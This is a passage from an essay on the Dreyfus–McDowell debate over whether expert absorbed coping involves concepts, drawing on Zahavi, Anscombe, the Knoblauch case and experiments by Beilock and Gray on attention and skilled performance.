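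The philosopher Taylor Carman reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the idea of merging. In a good conversation, people respond to small changes of tempo and mood that they would find hard to think about, although they know who they are talking to and what about. McDowell might say that they could use a demonstrative concept, such as "that change of tempo", but they could do so only if they noticed the change well enough to think "that".

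### Acting without an "I"

McDowell adapted a remark of Kant's and wrote that "in action there must always be an 'I do'". Dreyfus turned this against him:

1. If conceptual capacities are at work in an action, there is an "I" who is aware of doing it.
2. In fully absorbed coping there is no "I", not even an implicit one.
3. So conceptual capacities are not at work in fully absorbed coping.

Dreyfus's evidence consists mostly of first-person reports. Sartre wrote that the "I" had disappeared while he ran. It came back when he remembered the episode, but he thought the experience had also left a trace with no "I" in it. Dreyfus once heard a chess grandmaster say that, under extreme time pressure, he sometimes found his arm making a move before he could take in the position. The basketball player Larry Bird said he had often passed the ball and only realised it a moment later.

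These reports show different things. Sartre was aware of the streetcar but not of himself, Bird realized what he had done slightly after doing it, and the grandmaster described something that sometimes happened under extreme conditions. Dreyfus also accepts that an "I" plans and begins a dinner or a walk, and denies only that people experience an "I" carrying out the smaller movements involved. This narrower claim is much easier to believe, but McDowell could accept a good deal of it, because someone can intentionally eat dinner without separately intending each movement of her arm.

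Dreyfus distinguishes absorbed coping from mere reflex. He says that a person's coping is her own because she can break it off, and that this is why she takes responsibility for it. She need not be aware of herself while absorbed, but she must be able to start monitoring what she is doing. Her brain compares how things are going with how they went in the past, and if something is wrong it sends an *alarm signal*. She then pays attention and adjusts.

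In *The Dreyfus-McDowell Debate and the Limits of Reason*, Hollingsworth (2018) objects that it is hard to see how the "I" comes back after an absence like this, or why people need it if they do best without it. The alarm signal answers part of this objection by explaining what makes the person start paying attention and why she would need to, but it doesn't explain how she recognises the activity already under way as her own.

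Dreyfus's remark about responsibility is harder to reconcile with the rest of his view. In 2013 he compared Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers, and we don't usually hold sleepwalkers responsible for what they do. He could reply that the swimmer, unlike the sleepwalker, can stop, but then she seems responsible only for carrying on. This reply partly answers O'Connor's worry that nobody could ask whether an absorbed person was acting on the wrong reasons. We could ask the swimmer why she didn't stop, though we still couldn't ask whether she had been responding to the wrong thing.

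The alarm signal also limits what Dreyfus's arguments show about intuitive verdicts. The number theorist was reading fluently until an inequality stopped her. Dreyfus describes the alarm as a response to trouble in a person's own performance, but if we extend the idea to reading, her unease looks like an alarm. On his account, her absorption ends there and she begins to attend. Her verdict that the step is wrong also has a thinkable object, the step. So even if the arguments about absorption succeed, they apply to her fluent reading, and perhaps to whatever set off the alarm, but not to her verdict.

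### Zahavi's objection

Zahavi (2012), in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, asks whether absorbed coping, as Dreyfus describes it, is an experience at all. Dreyfus sometimes suggests that it is not. He compares the coper to a pilot following a radio beacon that gives a warning only when the plane strays off course, and says that while the plane is on course "there is no experience at all". But elsewhere he writes of *felt* solicitations and of experiencing the situation as drawing movements out of us.

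If absorbed coping is completely unconscious, it is hard to see how there could be a phenomenology of it, since phenomenology describes experience. If it is an experience, Zahavi argues, the person must have been minimally aware of it while she was having it, or she would have no first-hand knowledge to draw on when she describes it later. He means that the experience was present to her in a way that it could not be to anyone else, even though she wasn't watching herself or thinking about it. Zahavi points out that Sartre held this view too. In *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre distinguishes this basic self-awareness from the ego, which he takes to be a product of reflection. Dreyfus relied on an earlier work, in which Sartre denies only the ego.

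Zahavi also challenges Dreyfus's distrust of reflection. Dreyfus holds that reflecting on absorbed coping transforms it. To know that, he would have to compare the original experience with the transformed one, and it is unclear how he could access the original without reflecting. He can't rely on what experts say about their experience, because he regards such reports as fabrications after the fact. He might infer from their behaviour what absorption is like, but Zahavi doubts that the result would count as phenomenology.

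The best answer Dreyfus could give is that absorbed experience is real but concerns only the world. The runner experiences just the streetcar and its pull. Later she remembers what the street was like and adds the "I" when she tells the story, much as Sartre said. This requires a memory of the streetcar but no earlier awareness of herself. The alarm signal could also help, because a person jolted out of absorption can notice the contrast with the moment before. Her style of life could explain what makes the experience hers, since Dreyfus suggested in 2013 that a person's style of life affects what solicits them and that they need not be aware of this.

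Zahavi rejects the idea that experience presents only the world. He points out that seeing a green square is different from remembering or imagining the same square. This shows that there is more to an experience than its object. It is less clear that the extra element is self-awareness, so Dreyfus's answer seems defensible to me.

That answer would require Dreyfus to give up the remark that there is no experience while all goes well, and to trust memory and reflection more than he does. It also weakens the merging argument. If the runner can recall the pull of the streetcar well enough to describe it, she is holding on to something and identifying it again, which she could not do if that argument were right.

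Zahavi's objection does not help McDowell much either, because Zahavi thinks that infants and many animals have this basic self-awareness without having concepts. If Zahavi is right, Dreyfus is wrong that nobody is aware of acting during absorbed coping, but could still be right that the coping is not conceptual.

### Capacities that are not always at work

Dreyfus also argues that McDowell has given no good reason to believe that concepts are involved in everything adults do:

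1. A person can have a capacity that is not at work at a given moment.
2. McDowell infers that conceptual capacities are at work in absorbed coping from the fact that adults have them.
3. So McDowell has not shown that they are at work there.

The inference that Dreyfus attacks is certainly bad, since someone who can speak French is not speaking it while she swims. But Dreyfus's objection could show at most that McDowell has not proved his case, and only if McDowell has no other grounds for it. Dreyfus seems to recognise this, since he says that a real argument for McDowell's claim would be an important contribution.

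A capacity can also operate without anyone deliberately using it. If the French speaker overhears a conversation on a train, she understands it whether she wants to or not. Dreyfus complains that it isn't clear what it means for concepts to pervade our coping without a description of what that is like. But the French speaker's knowledge of grammar helps her understand the conversation, and using that knowledge need not feel like anything to her.

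### Infants, animals and the ground floor

In his 2006 paper Dreyfus compared knowledge to a building. Concepts occupy the upper floors, and the ground floor consists of coping skills that we share with animals and with infants who cannot yet speak. The argument is roughly this:

1. Infants and animals cope without concepts.
2. Adults share these coping skills, and their conceptual abilities depend on them.
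3. So the coping on which adults' concepts depend is not conceptual.

By 2007 he preferred to call coping a background, because "ground floor" might suggest a foundation that nobody could doubt.

The argument is attractive because it begins to explain how children acquire concepts. McDowell says that children acquire minds by learning a language, and Zahavi asks how an infant without a mind could learn a language. Dreyfus can reply that the infant already copes skilfully with the people and things around it.

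But adults and infants could share a skill without exercising it in the same way. Zahavi suggests that McDowell could compare learning a language to mixing dye into water. The dye colours all the water, and language might likewise change all of a person's experience, including the parts that resemble an infant's. Dreyfus himself notes Heidegger's view that humans, unlike animals, always cope with beings *as* beings, but he sets it aside as a claim about what we are, not about how our experience feels.

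Because Dreyfus says that coping is not conceptual, he must also avoid the Myth of the Given. In 2013 he tried to do this by proposing a third space, of *meaning*, distinct from the space of causes and the space of reasons. A door can invite someone to go out before she judges anything, and this invitation is more than a bare sensation. In *Detachment, Involvement, and Rationality*, Dreyfus accepts that the demands of a situation are not available as reasons and exist only in what people do. That works well enough if nobody uses the invitation to justify a belief, but the number theorist has reached a judgement, and her colleague wants to know what supports it. Heras Escribano objects that Dreyfus never explains how things we perceive come to be open to rational analysis.

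Zahavi notices a further tension between Dreyfus's examples. Chess masters and fighter pilots used concepts while learning, so at best they show that concepts can drop out of a skill, whereas infants, who never had concepts, show at best that some skills never needed any. Evidence for one claim does not support the other. Infants cannot read proofs, so Dreyfus's case about the number theorist depends on whether the concepts she learned with have dropped out, and the five stages of skill did not show that they had.

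## McDowell's case that absorbed coping is conceptual

McDowell has an argument that absorbed coping involves concepts, though Dreyfus thought he had none. The argument begins with perception, and McDowell needs a further step to extend it to skilled action.

### From perception to action

The argument in *Mind and World* (1994) builds on the Myth of the Given:

1. What a person sees can give her a reason to judge that something is so.
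2. Only something with the kind of content she could judge can give her such a reason.
3. So what she sees has content that she could judge.

If someone sees that a book is green, what she sees is something she could also assert, doubt or draw conclusions from. *McDowell's New Conceptualism* puts the point in terms of rational people's ability to tell whether their grounds for a judgement are good enough. McDowell thinks they could not do this if their experience had no conceptual content.

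McDowell sets a high standard for what counts as conceptual. In a passage that Gehrman and Schwenkler quote, he says that the capacities that operate in experience can also be used in active thinking, including when a person considers whether her own reasons are good. He therefore has to explain how such capacities could operate in seeing, since people don't decide how things look to them. One of his examples is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal. On McDowell's view, her concept of length operates in how the lines look to her, even though she can't choose how they look.

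Cheng (2015), in *Self, Action, and Passivity*, thinks McDowell's whole dispute with Dreyfus depends on whether concepts can operate in something passive. If they can, a skilled response can involve concepts even when the person doesn't choose it.

In *Mind and World* McDowell says only a little about action. Adapting a slogan of Kant's, he writes that "movements of limbs without concepts are mere happenings, not expressions of agency". Roughly, the idea is that if concepts belonged only to an intention formed in advance, and the body did the rest, someone who meant to wave would be like someone who presses a button and waits to see what happens. McDowell wants the movement of her arm to be her waving, and not just a result of her decision to wave.

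Cheng reports that the philosopher Alva Noë told him he doubted that an account of perception would carry over to action, because the two are so different. One important difference is that experience has to support beliefs, which is why the Myth of the Given is a problem for it, whereas catching a ball does not have to support anything. So even if McDowell is right about perception, he needs separate grounds for what he says about action.

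### The woman and the dog

In his "Response to Dreyfus" (2007), McDowell describes a woman walking across a park who catches a frisbee on the spur of the moment as it flies towards her. She does not deliberate or say anything to herself. A dog could have made much the same catch, but McDowell says that the woman is realising a concept and the dog is not.

A *practical concept* is a concept of something to do, and a person realises it by doing that thing. Someone who judges that a book is green applies a concept to something already there, whereas the woman in the park brings about the thing her concept is of. Her concept is also demonstrative, since she could express it by saying "catching this". McDowell means that she uses the concept in making the catch, not that she has the thought first and then acts on it.

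Catching is a *basic action* for a skilled catcher, as she does not do it by intentionally doing something else. She has to stretch out her arm and close her fingers at the right moment, but she does not set out to make these movements as steps towards a catch. McDowell therefore does not need to find a separate concept for each movement. Dreyfus was even persuaded by McDowell's suggestion that the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who lost his ability to make easy throws, might have been trying to turn such movements into actions in their own right.

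According to McDowell, the woman differs from the dog because her catching the frisbee comes within the scope of her practical rationality. He says this is true even if, when asked why she caught it, she can only answer, "No particular reason; I just felt like it."

That answer is compatible with acting intentionally, for McDowell, even though it sounds like an admission that reasons had nothing to do with the action. He draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to it. The question can apply even if the answer is "For no reason", just as someone with empty pockets can properly answer "None" when asked how much money is in them. To reject the question, a person would have to say something like "I didn't know I was doing that."

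The woman in the park doesn't reject the question of why she caught the frisbee, because she knew that she was catching it. If a boy complains that she has spoiled his game, she can see that "I felt like it" was a poor reason, apologise, and leave the next one alone. Someone could train the dog to leave frisbees alone, but could not get him to see that his reason was a poor one. The woman may still be unable to say what guided her timing or her grip, but McDowell's argument does not require her to.

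Dreyfus complains that McDowell can describe an arm shooting out, or a hand taking the shape of a doorknob, only as a meaningless bodily movement or as something a person does for a reason, and that neither description fits. McDowell has a fair reply about the woman who catches the frisbee. Her arm's movement is part of the catch, so it is not meaningless and doesn't need a reason of its own. This reply works only if the movement is part of some larger action that she knows she is performing. It would cover the grandmaster who found his arm making a move before he had taken in the position only if he knew he was playing chess, as he presumably did.

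### Practical wisdom

The two men first argued about *phronesis*, the practical wisdom that enables a good person to see what a particular situation calls for. When a friend says she is fine and would rather be alone, a wise person sees at once whether to stay or go. He may have no principle for telling such cases apart, and even if he had one, he would still have to see whether it applied.

McDowell had defended this reading of Aristotle for years. A writer in Commonweal explains that McDowell rejects the idea that practical wisdom is abstract knowledge of how to apply general rules. Van Grunsven, who compares McDowell's reading of Aristotle with Dreyfus's and prefers McDowell's, points out that both men treat practical wisdom as a way of perceiving. But for McDowell, the wise person perceives reasons. For example, he sees that his friend is upset, stays with her because of it, and could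 give that as his reason for staying.

Cheng thinks McDowell's work on Wittgenstein should have warned Dreyfus not to read McDowell as saying that the wise person applies general principles. McDowell argued in that work that a person can follow a rule without first interpreting it, as someone who has learned to follow signposts just goes where the sign points. If she always needed an interpretation to tell her what the rule required, she would need another to tell her how to take the first, and so on, and she would never act.

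Dreyfus apologised for that mistake in *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), but Cheng points out that about ten pages later Dreyfus still contrasts "detached conceptual intentionality" with involved motor intentionality, as if conceptual thought had to be detached.

Once we set these misreadings aside, much of Dreyfus's evidence about experts no longer counts against McDowell, who can accept that experts act without deliberating, follow no general principles, and don't put what they are doing into words. But the example of practical wisdom doesn't prove McDowell right either, because Dreyfus could say that the wise person responds to his friend without concepts and finds the words "she was upset" only when somebody asks.

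### Content that nobody has put into words

McDowell's answer depends on a distinction between having conceptual content and having put it into words. He explains it in "What Myth?" (2007), in a passage that the philosopher Tim Thornton quotes in a blog post, *categorial unity* (2007). An experience that shows a person how the world is may contain much that she has no words for, or that she has words for but has not noticed. McDowell says that all of this content is already in a form suitable for thought. To make some of it the content of a concept, she needs only to focus on it and either name it or recognise that a word she already has fits it.

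Suppose a carpenter looks at a plank and sees a shade of brown that is new to her. She can think "that shade", and later call it "burnt honey". On McDowell's view, neither the thought nor the name changes what she saw, because her experience already had enough structure for her to pick out the shade.

McDowell needs to say why an animal's experience isn't like this too, since a cat also sees the plank. He says that learning a language changes what affordances are for us. In "What Myth?" he considers a gap in a barrier. Both a cat and a person will respond to the gap if they want to get through. But the person can also know about the gap when she has no wish to go through it. She can tell someone else about it, or wonder who made it. Using a distinction from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, McDowell says that the cat only inhabits an environment, while the person also has a world. He thinks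 she still has a world when she goes through the gap without stopping to think.

Dreyfus replied that neither the person nor the cat normally experiences the gap *as* a gap, because they both just go through it. He may be right about how it feels, but that does not settle McDowell's point, which is about what the person is in a position to do with her experience.

### The cardinal

McDowell changed his view of perception soon after the exchange with Dreyfus. In *Mind and World* he had assumed that the content of an experience is *propositional*, meaning that it has the form of a complete claim, such as "there is a cardinal on the branch". He had also assumed that this content includes everything the person can know from the experience without inference. He gave up both assumptions in *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008).

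One problem for the old view is saying which claims an experience contains. Thornton recalls an example that James Conant gave at a conference with McDowell. Someone looking round a hotel room could judge that it contains a bed, a chair and a desk, that it contains the kind of furniture found in hotels, or just that there are some medium-sized objects in front of her. The way the room looks doesn't seem to favour any one of these claims as the content of her experience.

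McDowell's example is a birdwatcher who sees a cardinal, a red North American songbird, and immediately knows what it is, without comparing it to a picture. A beginner beside him can't identify it and may never have heard of cardinals, but the bird may look exactly the same to her. So McDowell no longer says that the concept *cardinal* is part of the birdwatcher's experience. The experience presents the bird, and his ability to recognise cardinals then lets him know what it is.

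McDowell calls the remaining content *intuitional*, using "intuition" in Kant's sense and not to mean a hunch. It includes colour, shape, size, position and movement. It also has a kind of unity, since the birdwatcher sees one thing that perches and hops rather than a collection of coloured patches. McDowell suggests the word "animal" captures this unity. When someone makes a claim, she puts several meanings together, but intuitional content comes to her already unified. To think about some part of it, she has to carve that part out. McDowell still calls this content conceptual, because she could carve out any part of it.

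Thornton finds this hard to follow. On the old view, an experience could clearly support a judgement because a person could judge exactly what she saw. It is less clear on the new view what the birdwatcher's experience and judgement have in common, or how one supports the other if he makes no inference. The philosopher Tim Crane has pointed out that many defenders of nonconceptual content could accept the new view, because they also think that experience presents a rich scene, parts of which people later bring under concepts.

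The change matters for expertise, though McDowell did not make it with experts in mind. If the number theorist's recognition is like the birdwatcher's, the inequality may look the same to her as to a student, and the two differ in what they can recognise. Her verdict, "this step is wrong", is still conceptual, because it is a judgement. But we can no longer assume that the concept *too strong* was part of how the inequality looked to her. If her colleague asks what supports her verdict, much of the answer is now her ability to recognise bad steps, and he may want to know how good that ability is. She could still carve out a feature of the inequality to show him, but it need not be what set off her recognition.

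### The "I do"

Dreyfus took McDowell's "I do" to mean that a person is aware of herself as she acts. But McDowell introduced it as the answer to "Who acts?", to register that a person knows about her own actions from the inside. If someone asks the woman in the park who caught the frisbee, she can say "I did" without checking. If she saw a film of the park, she might have to work out which figure was her.

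Robert Pippin, a philosopher known for his work on Hegel, defended McDowell along these lines in Schear's 2013 volume. He argued that conceptual activity is not something people do in addition to perceiving and acting. On this view, when the woman catches the frisbee, knowing what she is doing is part of what makes the catch her action, rather than a separate act of observing herself.

Sartre's report that the "I" disappeared as he ran for a streetcar is compatible with McDowell's view. Sartre was not thinking about himself as he ran, but if a friend had shouted "What are you doing?", he could have answered "Catching the streetcar" without stopping to find out. His report would be a problem for McDowell only if he had needed to observe himself before he could answer.

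Dreyfus admits in a note that Heidegger may support McDowell here, because Heidegger writes that a kind of self-awareness accompanies everything a human being does. Dreyfus sides instead with Merleau-Ponty, who thought that the body is enough to give experience a point of view, and with the scientific models behind his idea of an alarm signal. These models may be right about when people start to monitor themselves, but they don't show that someone whose run is going smoothly couldn't say what she was doing.

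However, Zahavi's minimal self-awareness would not be enough for McDowell, who requires the person to know what she is doing as well as that the experience is hers.

Pippin has since changed his mind. In a later book he says that Heidegger was right, and that he had been too confident that people's grasp of what things mean for them must always involve self-reflection. A defender of McDowell could reply that Pippin concedes more than he needs to, because a person can know what she is doing without reflecting on it.

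### Whether the thesis is true by definition

McDowell's claim that the content of experience *could* be put into words may seem too easy to defend. If Dreyfus describes a subtle pull that a door exerts on someone who is leaving, he has put it into words, so McDowell can say that it was conceptual all along. If describing any counterexample turns it into a confirmation, the thesis is true only because of how McDowell uses the word "conceptual".

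McDowell claims that a person who puts her absorbed coping into words can simply take over content she already had. She might instead produce something new that only corresponds to that content, as someone who draws a map of her walk produces lines and symbols that were not part of the walk. If so, McDowell's thesis is false and Dreyfus is right, however good her description is. But it is hard to see how anyone could find out, because her description might be the same in either case.

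McDowell offers one test in *Mind and World*. He says that someone has a demonstrative concept of a shade only if she can keep the shade in mind for at least a short time after she stops seeing it. Otherwise, her words "that shade" would not express a thought. This puts the thesis at some risk, because people can usually distinguish two shades side by side more finely than they can recognise either of them later. Small changes of tempo in a conversation may fail the test for the same reason. McDowell could say that a very brief memory is enough, but his condition would then rule out less.

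The test is less of a threat to McDowell's claims about action, because "catching this" is much easier to keep in mind. The woman knows what she did and could intend to do it again. But if she says she caught the frisbee "like *this*", meaning the exact way her fingers closed on it, she may be unable to repeat that or recognise it in someone else. McDowell's account therefore looks strong for whole actions but weak for the fine detail of how people carry them out.

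### Capacities that are at work

In his objection about unused capacities, Dreyfus wrote that capacities "can't pervade anything". This is a fair criticism of McDowell's wording. But McDowell argues that concepts are at work in the woman's catch because she catches the frisbee intentionally and knows that she is doing so. He does not infer it from her having the concepts.

There must still be a difference between her concepts being at work during the catch and their becoming active only afterwards. Suppose a purely nonconceptual skill moves her arm, and she uses concepts only when somebody asks what she is doing. We would then expect her to find out what she did much as a bystander does, by observing or remembering it. Usually she doesn't need to. Her understanding can also affect what she does. If she hears "Leave it, it's for the dog!" while her arm is still moving, she may pull back, which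 she can do because she understands both what the shout means and that she is about to catch the thing. McDowell explains these facts better than someone who says her concepts were idle during the catch.

Dreyfus could answer that the shout breaks her absorption, and that she starts using concepts only then. But the shout would mean nothing to her unless she already knew, in some way, what she was in the middle of doing. Dreyfus can still insist that this earlier knowledge was not conceptual, and McDowell has no decisive reply. His best reply is that, if asked, she would say just what she already knew, and it would be odd if being asked changed the nature of that knowledge.

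This argument covers only what a person knows she is doing. If Larry Bird sometimes realised only afterwards that he had passed the ball, he could have said at the time that he was playing basketball, but not that he was passing. McDowell can call the pass part of an intentional action, as he can with the movement of the woman's arm. But players, coaches and reporters ask about passes, and it seems strange to say that Bird had reasons for playing the game but not for passing the ball. In Dreyfus's best examples, someone likewise does something skilful and important without knowing at the time that she is doing it.

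The review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a related complaint about McDowell's 2013 chapter, in which he again describes intentional action as realising a concept of a thing to do. The reviewer thinks that neither McDowell nor the other contributors properly address Dreyfus's theory of how people acquire skills. Because of that theory, Dreyfus expects that experts will generally be unable to give reasons for what they do. The frisbee example doesn't answer this, because the woman needs no more expertise than most people have.

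### What the two men still disagree about

In *McDowell and Dreyfus on unreflective action* (2010), Erik Rietveld found that McDowell and Dreyfus, both drawing on Aristotle and Wittgenstein, stress embodied skill, the ability to discern what a particular situation requires, and responsiveness to the affordances that matter in it. He proposed to build an account of unreflective action on this common ground. His list is accurate, but the two could agree on all of it and still disagree about whether the discernment is conceptual.

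Cumming (2019), in *Conceptualism and Practical Significance*, accepts that motor intentionality plays a crucial part in skilled activity, but argues that it can make a response right or wrong only because it belongs to a wider set of conceptual capacities. His claim is plausible for a carpenter, whose grip on the hammer is right or wrong partly because of what she is making. It is less plausible for someone who moves around in front of a painting until she can see it well, since an animal can also move to get a better view, and can do so well or badly.

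In 2007 Dreyfus described the content of absorbed skill as "non-conceptual, non-propositional, non-rational and non-linguistic". McDowell can now agree with part of this, because since 2008 he has held that experience is not propositional, and he never thought people needed words for everything they experience. So he has to reject only "non-conceptual" and "non-rational". As Zahavi notes, Dreyfus objects only to how far McDowell thinks the mind extends, not to his conception of the mind.

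Two disagreements remain. The first is about what happens when a person acts with full absorption. McDowell thinks she always knows what she is doing in a way she could express, while Dreyfus thinks that at her best she may not, because there is no "I" to know it. The second is about how our skills are related to those of animals and infants. Dreyfus thinks our concepts depend on a nonconceptual kind of coping that we share with them. McDowell accepts that we share much of our bodily nature with other animals, but thinks that learning to give and ask for reasons makes our coping a different kind of activity, even when no one is asking us for reasons.

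The first disagreement is partly open to evidence, because someone could interrupt experts mid-task and ask what they are doing. It is hard to think of any observation that would settle the second, because both men expect a woman and a dog to catch a frisbee in much the same way.

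## Whether attention spoils expert performance

Asking an expert in the middle of a task what she is doing makes her attend to it, and Dreyfus thinks that this alone can make her perform worse. In 2007 he wrote that experts who attend to a solicitation while responding to it generally fall back from expertise to competence. If he is right, an expert cannot check her judgement while judging at her best. The number theorist might miss a bad step because she was monitoring how she read, when she could have caught it by reading fluently.

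Dreyfus also used this claim against McDowell. He argued that if an "I" were always quietly monitoring what a person does, attending to it would do no harm. Since attention does harm, he concluded that no "I" was there before the person started paying attention. But the self-knowledge McDowell has in mind is not monitoring, so it could be there even if monitoring does harm.

### Chuck Knoblauch's throw to first base

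Chuck Knoblauch played second base for the New York Yankees, and at some point he could no longer reliably make the short, routine throw to first base. Baseball people call this kind of trouble "the yips". The Association for Psychological Science's *Shortstop Psychology* mentions several other players who had it, including Steve Sax of the Los Angeles Dodgers, who made 30 errors in 1983 when he could no longer reliably make the same throw.

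Dreyfus believed Knoblauch had started thinking about how he threw. In *Overcoming the myth of the mental* he added that Knoblauch could still make difficult plays that left him no time to think. That fits Dreyfus's explanation, but such plays also leave no time to worry, and missing one is less embarrassing.

McDowell agreed that a kind of thinking had ruined Knoblauch's throwing, but he described that thinking differently. When Knoblauch was playing well, throwing to first was a basic action for him. McDowell suggested that he then began to intend the component movements, such as what his arm was doing, and could not throw well by trying to put them together. If so, the case shows that a person can ruin a skill by aiming at the wrong things, but it doesn't show that Knoblauch's earlier throws involved no concepts. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, McDowell wrote in 2013 that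 even when Knoblauch was not attending to his throws, he knew what he was doing and why: he was throwing to first to get a runner out.

Dreyfus accepted this explanation in a note to his 2007 reply, but he still believed that ordinary self-monitoring, including mere awareness that things are going well, is enough to break the flow and worsen performance. Knoblauch's case can't support that broader claim, because on either man's account Knoblauch was doing much more than noticing that things were going well.

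Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, questioned Dreyfus and McDowell's shared assumption that attention spoils expert performance. She pointed out in the 2013 volume that Knoblauch did not claim that thinking about his throws had caused the problem. The Association for Psychological Science says that nobody has proved the usual story about players who "overthink". Even if Knoblauch did think about his arm, he may have started because his throws were going wrong, as most people would.

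### Putting, dribbling and batting

Experimenters can avoid this problem by telling people what to attend to. In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), Beilock, Carr and colleagues tested 21 experienced golfers, all students, who putted on an indoor carpet from 1.2 to 1.5 metres away. The golfers took 20 practice putts and then 20 putts under each of two conditions, with half starting in each condition. In the *skill-focused* condition, they had to say "stop" at the exact moment the club finished its follow-through. In the *dual-task* condition, they listened to recorded tones while putting and said "tone" whenever they heard a particular one.

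During practice the ball stopped on average 15.1 centimetres from the target. When the golfers were distracted by listening for tones, it stopped 13.7 centimetres away, which was not reliably different from practice. When they were attending to the club, it stopped 19.4 centimetres away, so attention to the swing made them less accurate.

Beilock and colleagues then asked ten experienced footballers and ten novices, all right-footed, to dribble a ball round six cones as fast as they could, using only one foot at a time. In the skill-focused condition, the players heard a tone and had to say whether they had just touched the ball with the inside or the outside of the foot. In the dual-task condition, they listened to a list of words and repeated the word "thorn" when it came up. These were their average times in seconds:

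| Players and foot | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice, right | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice, left | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

Attending to the foot slowed the experienced players when they used their right foot and helped everyone else. It also helped the experienced players when they used their weaker left foot, and while attending to their feet they were faster with the left than with the right. This is the study's most impressive result, because it compares the same people following the same instruction. If the instruction had slowed them just because it was strange, it should have slowed both feet. Still, there were only ten experienced players, and each made two timed runs with each foot in each condition.

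The psychologist Rob Gray found a similar pattern in 2004, using a simulator in which batters swung at a virtual baseball. As Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain describe it in *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, a tone sounded at random moments, and the batters had to say either whether it was high or low, or whether the bat was moving up or down when they heard it. Experts batted as well as usual while judging the tone but worse while judging the bat, and novices showed the opposite pattern.

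Gray also wanted to explain *choking*, which psychologists usually define as performing worse because of pressure to do well. He offered the batters $20 if they improved by 15 per cent and told them that a teammate's prize depended on it too. The experts batted worse. They also became better at saying which way the bat was moving, but no better at judging the tone, which suggests that they were paying more attention to their swing. Gray found that batters in a slump also paid more attention to their swing. Human Kinetics' *Pressure for flawless performance creates distractions* points out that this attention might have caused the slump or resulted from it. Christensen and colleagues raise the same doubt about the result under pressure, so these findings, like Knoblauch's case, leave open whether the attention caused the poor performance.

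The basic finding about attention has held up better. In his own review of the field, Gray (2011) reported that experts perform worse when they attend to their movements, while less skilled performers do worse when they attend to something else. Beilock and Gray (2012), in *From attentional control to attentional spillover*, returned to golf and asked players whether a sound came nearer the start or the end of the part of the swing they were making. Expert golfers putted least accurately when they had to make this judgement. The replication would be more reassuring if it had come from researchers who took no part in the original studies.

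### What the players had to attend to

All these experimenters made people attend to odd things. A golfer doesn't normally need to know exactly when her club stops, since the ball has already gone. Christensen and colleagues explain why this matters with an example from Montero. Drivers have to be aware of the cars around them, even though having to look out for red cars and name their make would probably make them drive worse. Similarly, a footballer may benefit from some awareness of her feet even if reporting which side of her foot touched the ball slows her down.

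Christensen and colleagues accept that distraction alone doesn't explain the experiments' results, because attending to a movement harmed performance more than listening to tones did. But the experiments can't show that every kind of attention to one's own performance is harmful.

A later study, *Effects of focus of attention on baseball batting performance* (2007), varied the target of attention more widely by having college players attend to their hands, the bat, irrelevant tones, or the ball leaving the bat. The highly skilled players batted best when they attended to the ball. This is awkward for Dreyfus, who said that an expert in flow must respond without attending to her activity *or* to the objects that solicit it. It doesn't directly refute him, because the ball leaving the bat is the result of the swing, and the pitch is what solicited the swing. But attending to something closely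 connected with the task did not harm these players' batting.

Beilock and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion from their experiments than Dreyfus would have. They suggested that experts may do better when they attend to their plans and results, partly because this leaves less attention for the separate steps of a movement. They also thought that attending to the steps could help in training, when a player wants to change her technique and can accept playing worse for a while. Dreyfus claimed in a note that merely being aware that things are going well makes people perform worse. Beilock and colleagues would expect such awareness to be harmless or even useful, though they didn't test this and relied on earlier research.

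### Thought and automatic control together

Christensen and colleagues also object that the tasks were too easy. In an earlier putting experiment, experts hit 70 putts from one spot, and Gray's batters faced only two kinds of pitch, one fast and one slow. Experts may be able to listen for tones during such tasks because the tasks require little thought. A batter facing an excellent pitcher at a difficult point in a game might not have attention to spare.

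Their own theory, *Mesh*, divides control between automatic processes, which mostly carry out the movements, and thought, which keeps track of the situation, sets goals and adjusts the action to fit them. A golfer might think about how fast she wants the ball to reach the hole, but not about her wrists. The division can change, as when a pianist who usually thinks about expression turns her attention to the fingering in a difficult passage. According to Mesh, thought also contributes more as a task gets harder.

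The main argument for Mesh is that conditions vary too much for a skill to become fully automatic. Nobody could memorise the answers to every problem in mathematics the way a child memorises the multiplication table. Christensen and colleagues think putting on real golf courses is similar, since no two putts are quite alike. *Cognition in Skilled Action* (Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain 2016) extends the idea to almost all skilled action.

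This argument is weaker than it looks, because automatic processes can also adjust to new cases. CHREST, a chess program that learns chunks, recognises familiar patterns in new positions, and Dreyfus thinks experienced people respond to new situations based on old ones. The argument needs evidence that some adjustments are too large for automatic processes. *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* (2022) provides some. In this field study, a mountain biker had to cope with major changes in technique and equipment, and solved fairly complex problems while riding. But the rider was a learner, and Dreyfus agrees that learners think.

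Christensen and colleagues cite three interview studies of athletes who had choked. Most of the athletes blamed distraction, and few said they had been attending to their movements. If putting or batting needed no thought, it would be hard to explain why distraction did so much damage. The athletes may be wrong about the cause, just as many cricket batsmen were wrong about keeping their eye on the ball. A better test would be to distract experts during a task they find hard. Mesh predicts that they would perform worse, and a theory on which expert movement is fully automatic predicts that they would not.

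Montero goes further than Mesh and defends deliberate, conscious thought during performance. She argues against what she calls the "just-do-it" principle. According to Metapsychology's review of her 2016 book *Thought in Action*, she separates three claims within it: that experts at their best perform without thought, that thinking interferes with their performance, and that they should therefore avoid thinking. The putting and dribbling experiments support the second claim for one kind of thinking, but they are not evidence for the first, because the experimenters didn't find out what the players normally thought about. According to Mendola's review of the same book, Montero's own view is that the best expert performance frequently involves the conscious mental processes that people warn against.

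Her main evidence comes from ballet. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she describes deliberating on stage about how to respond to the music, and whispering instructions such as "stretch-lift-whoosh" to stay focused. She also says that performances on autopilot bore the dancer and lack spark. Dancers at the highest level constantly try to improve, which she thinks gives them a reason to keep paying attention.

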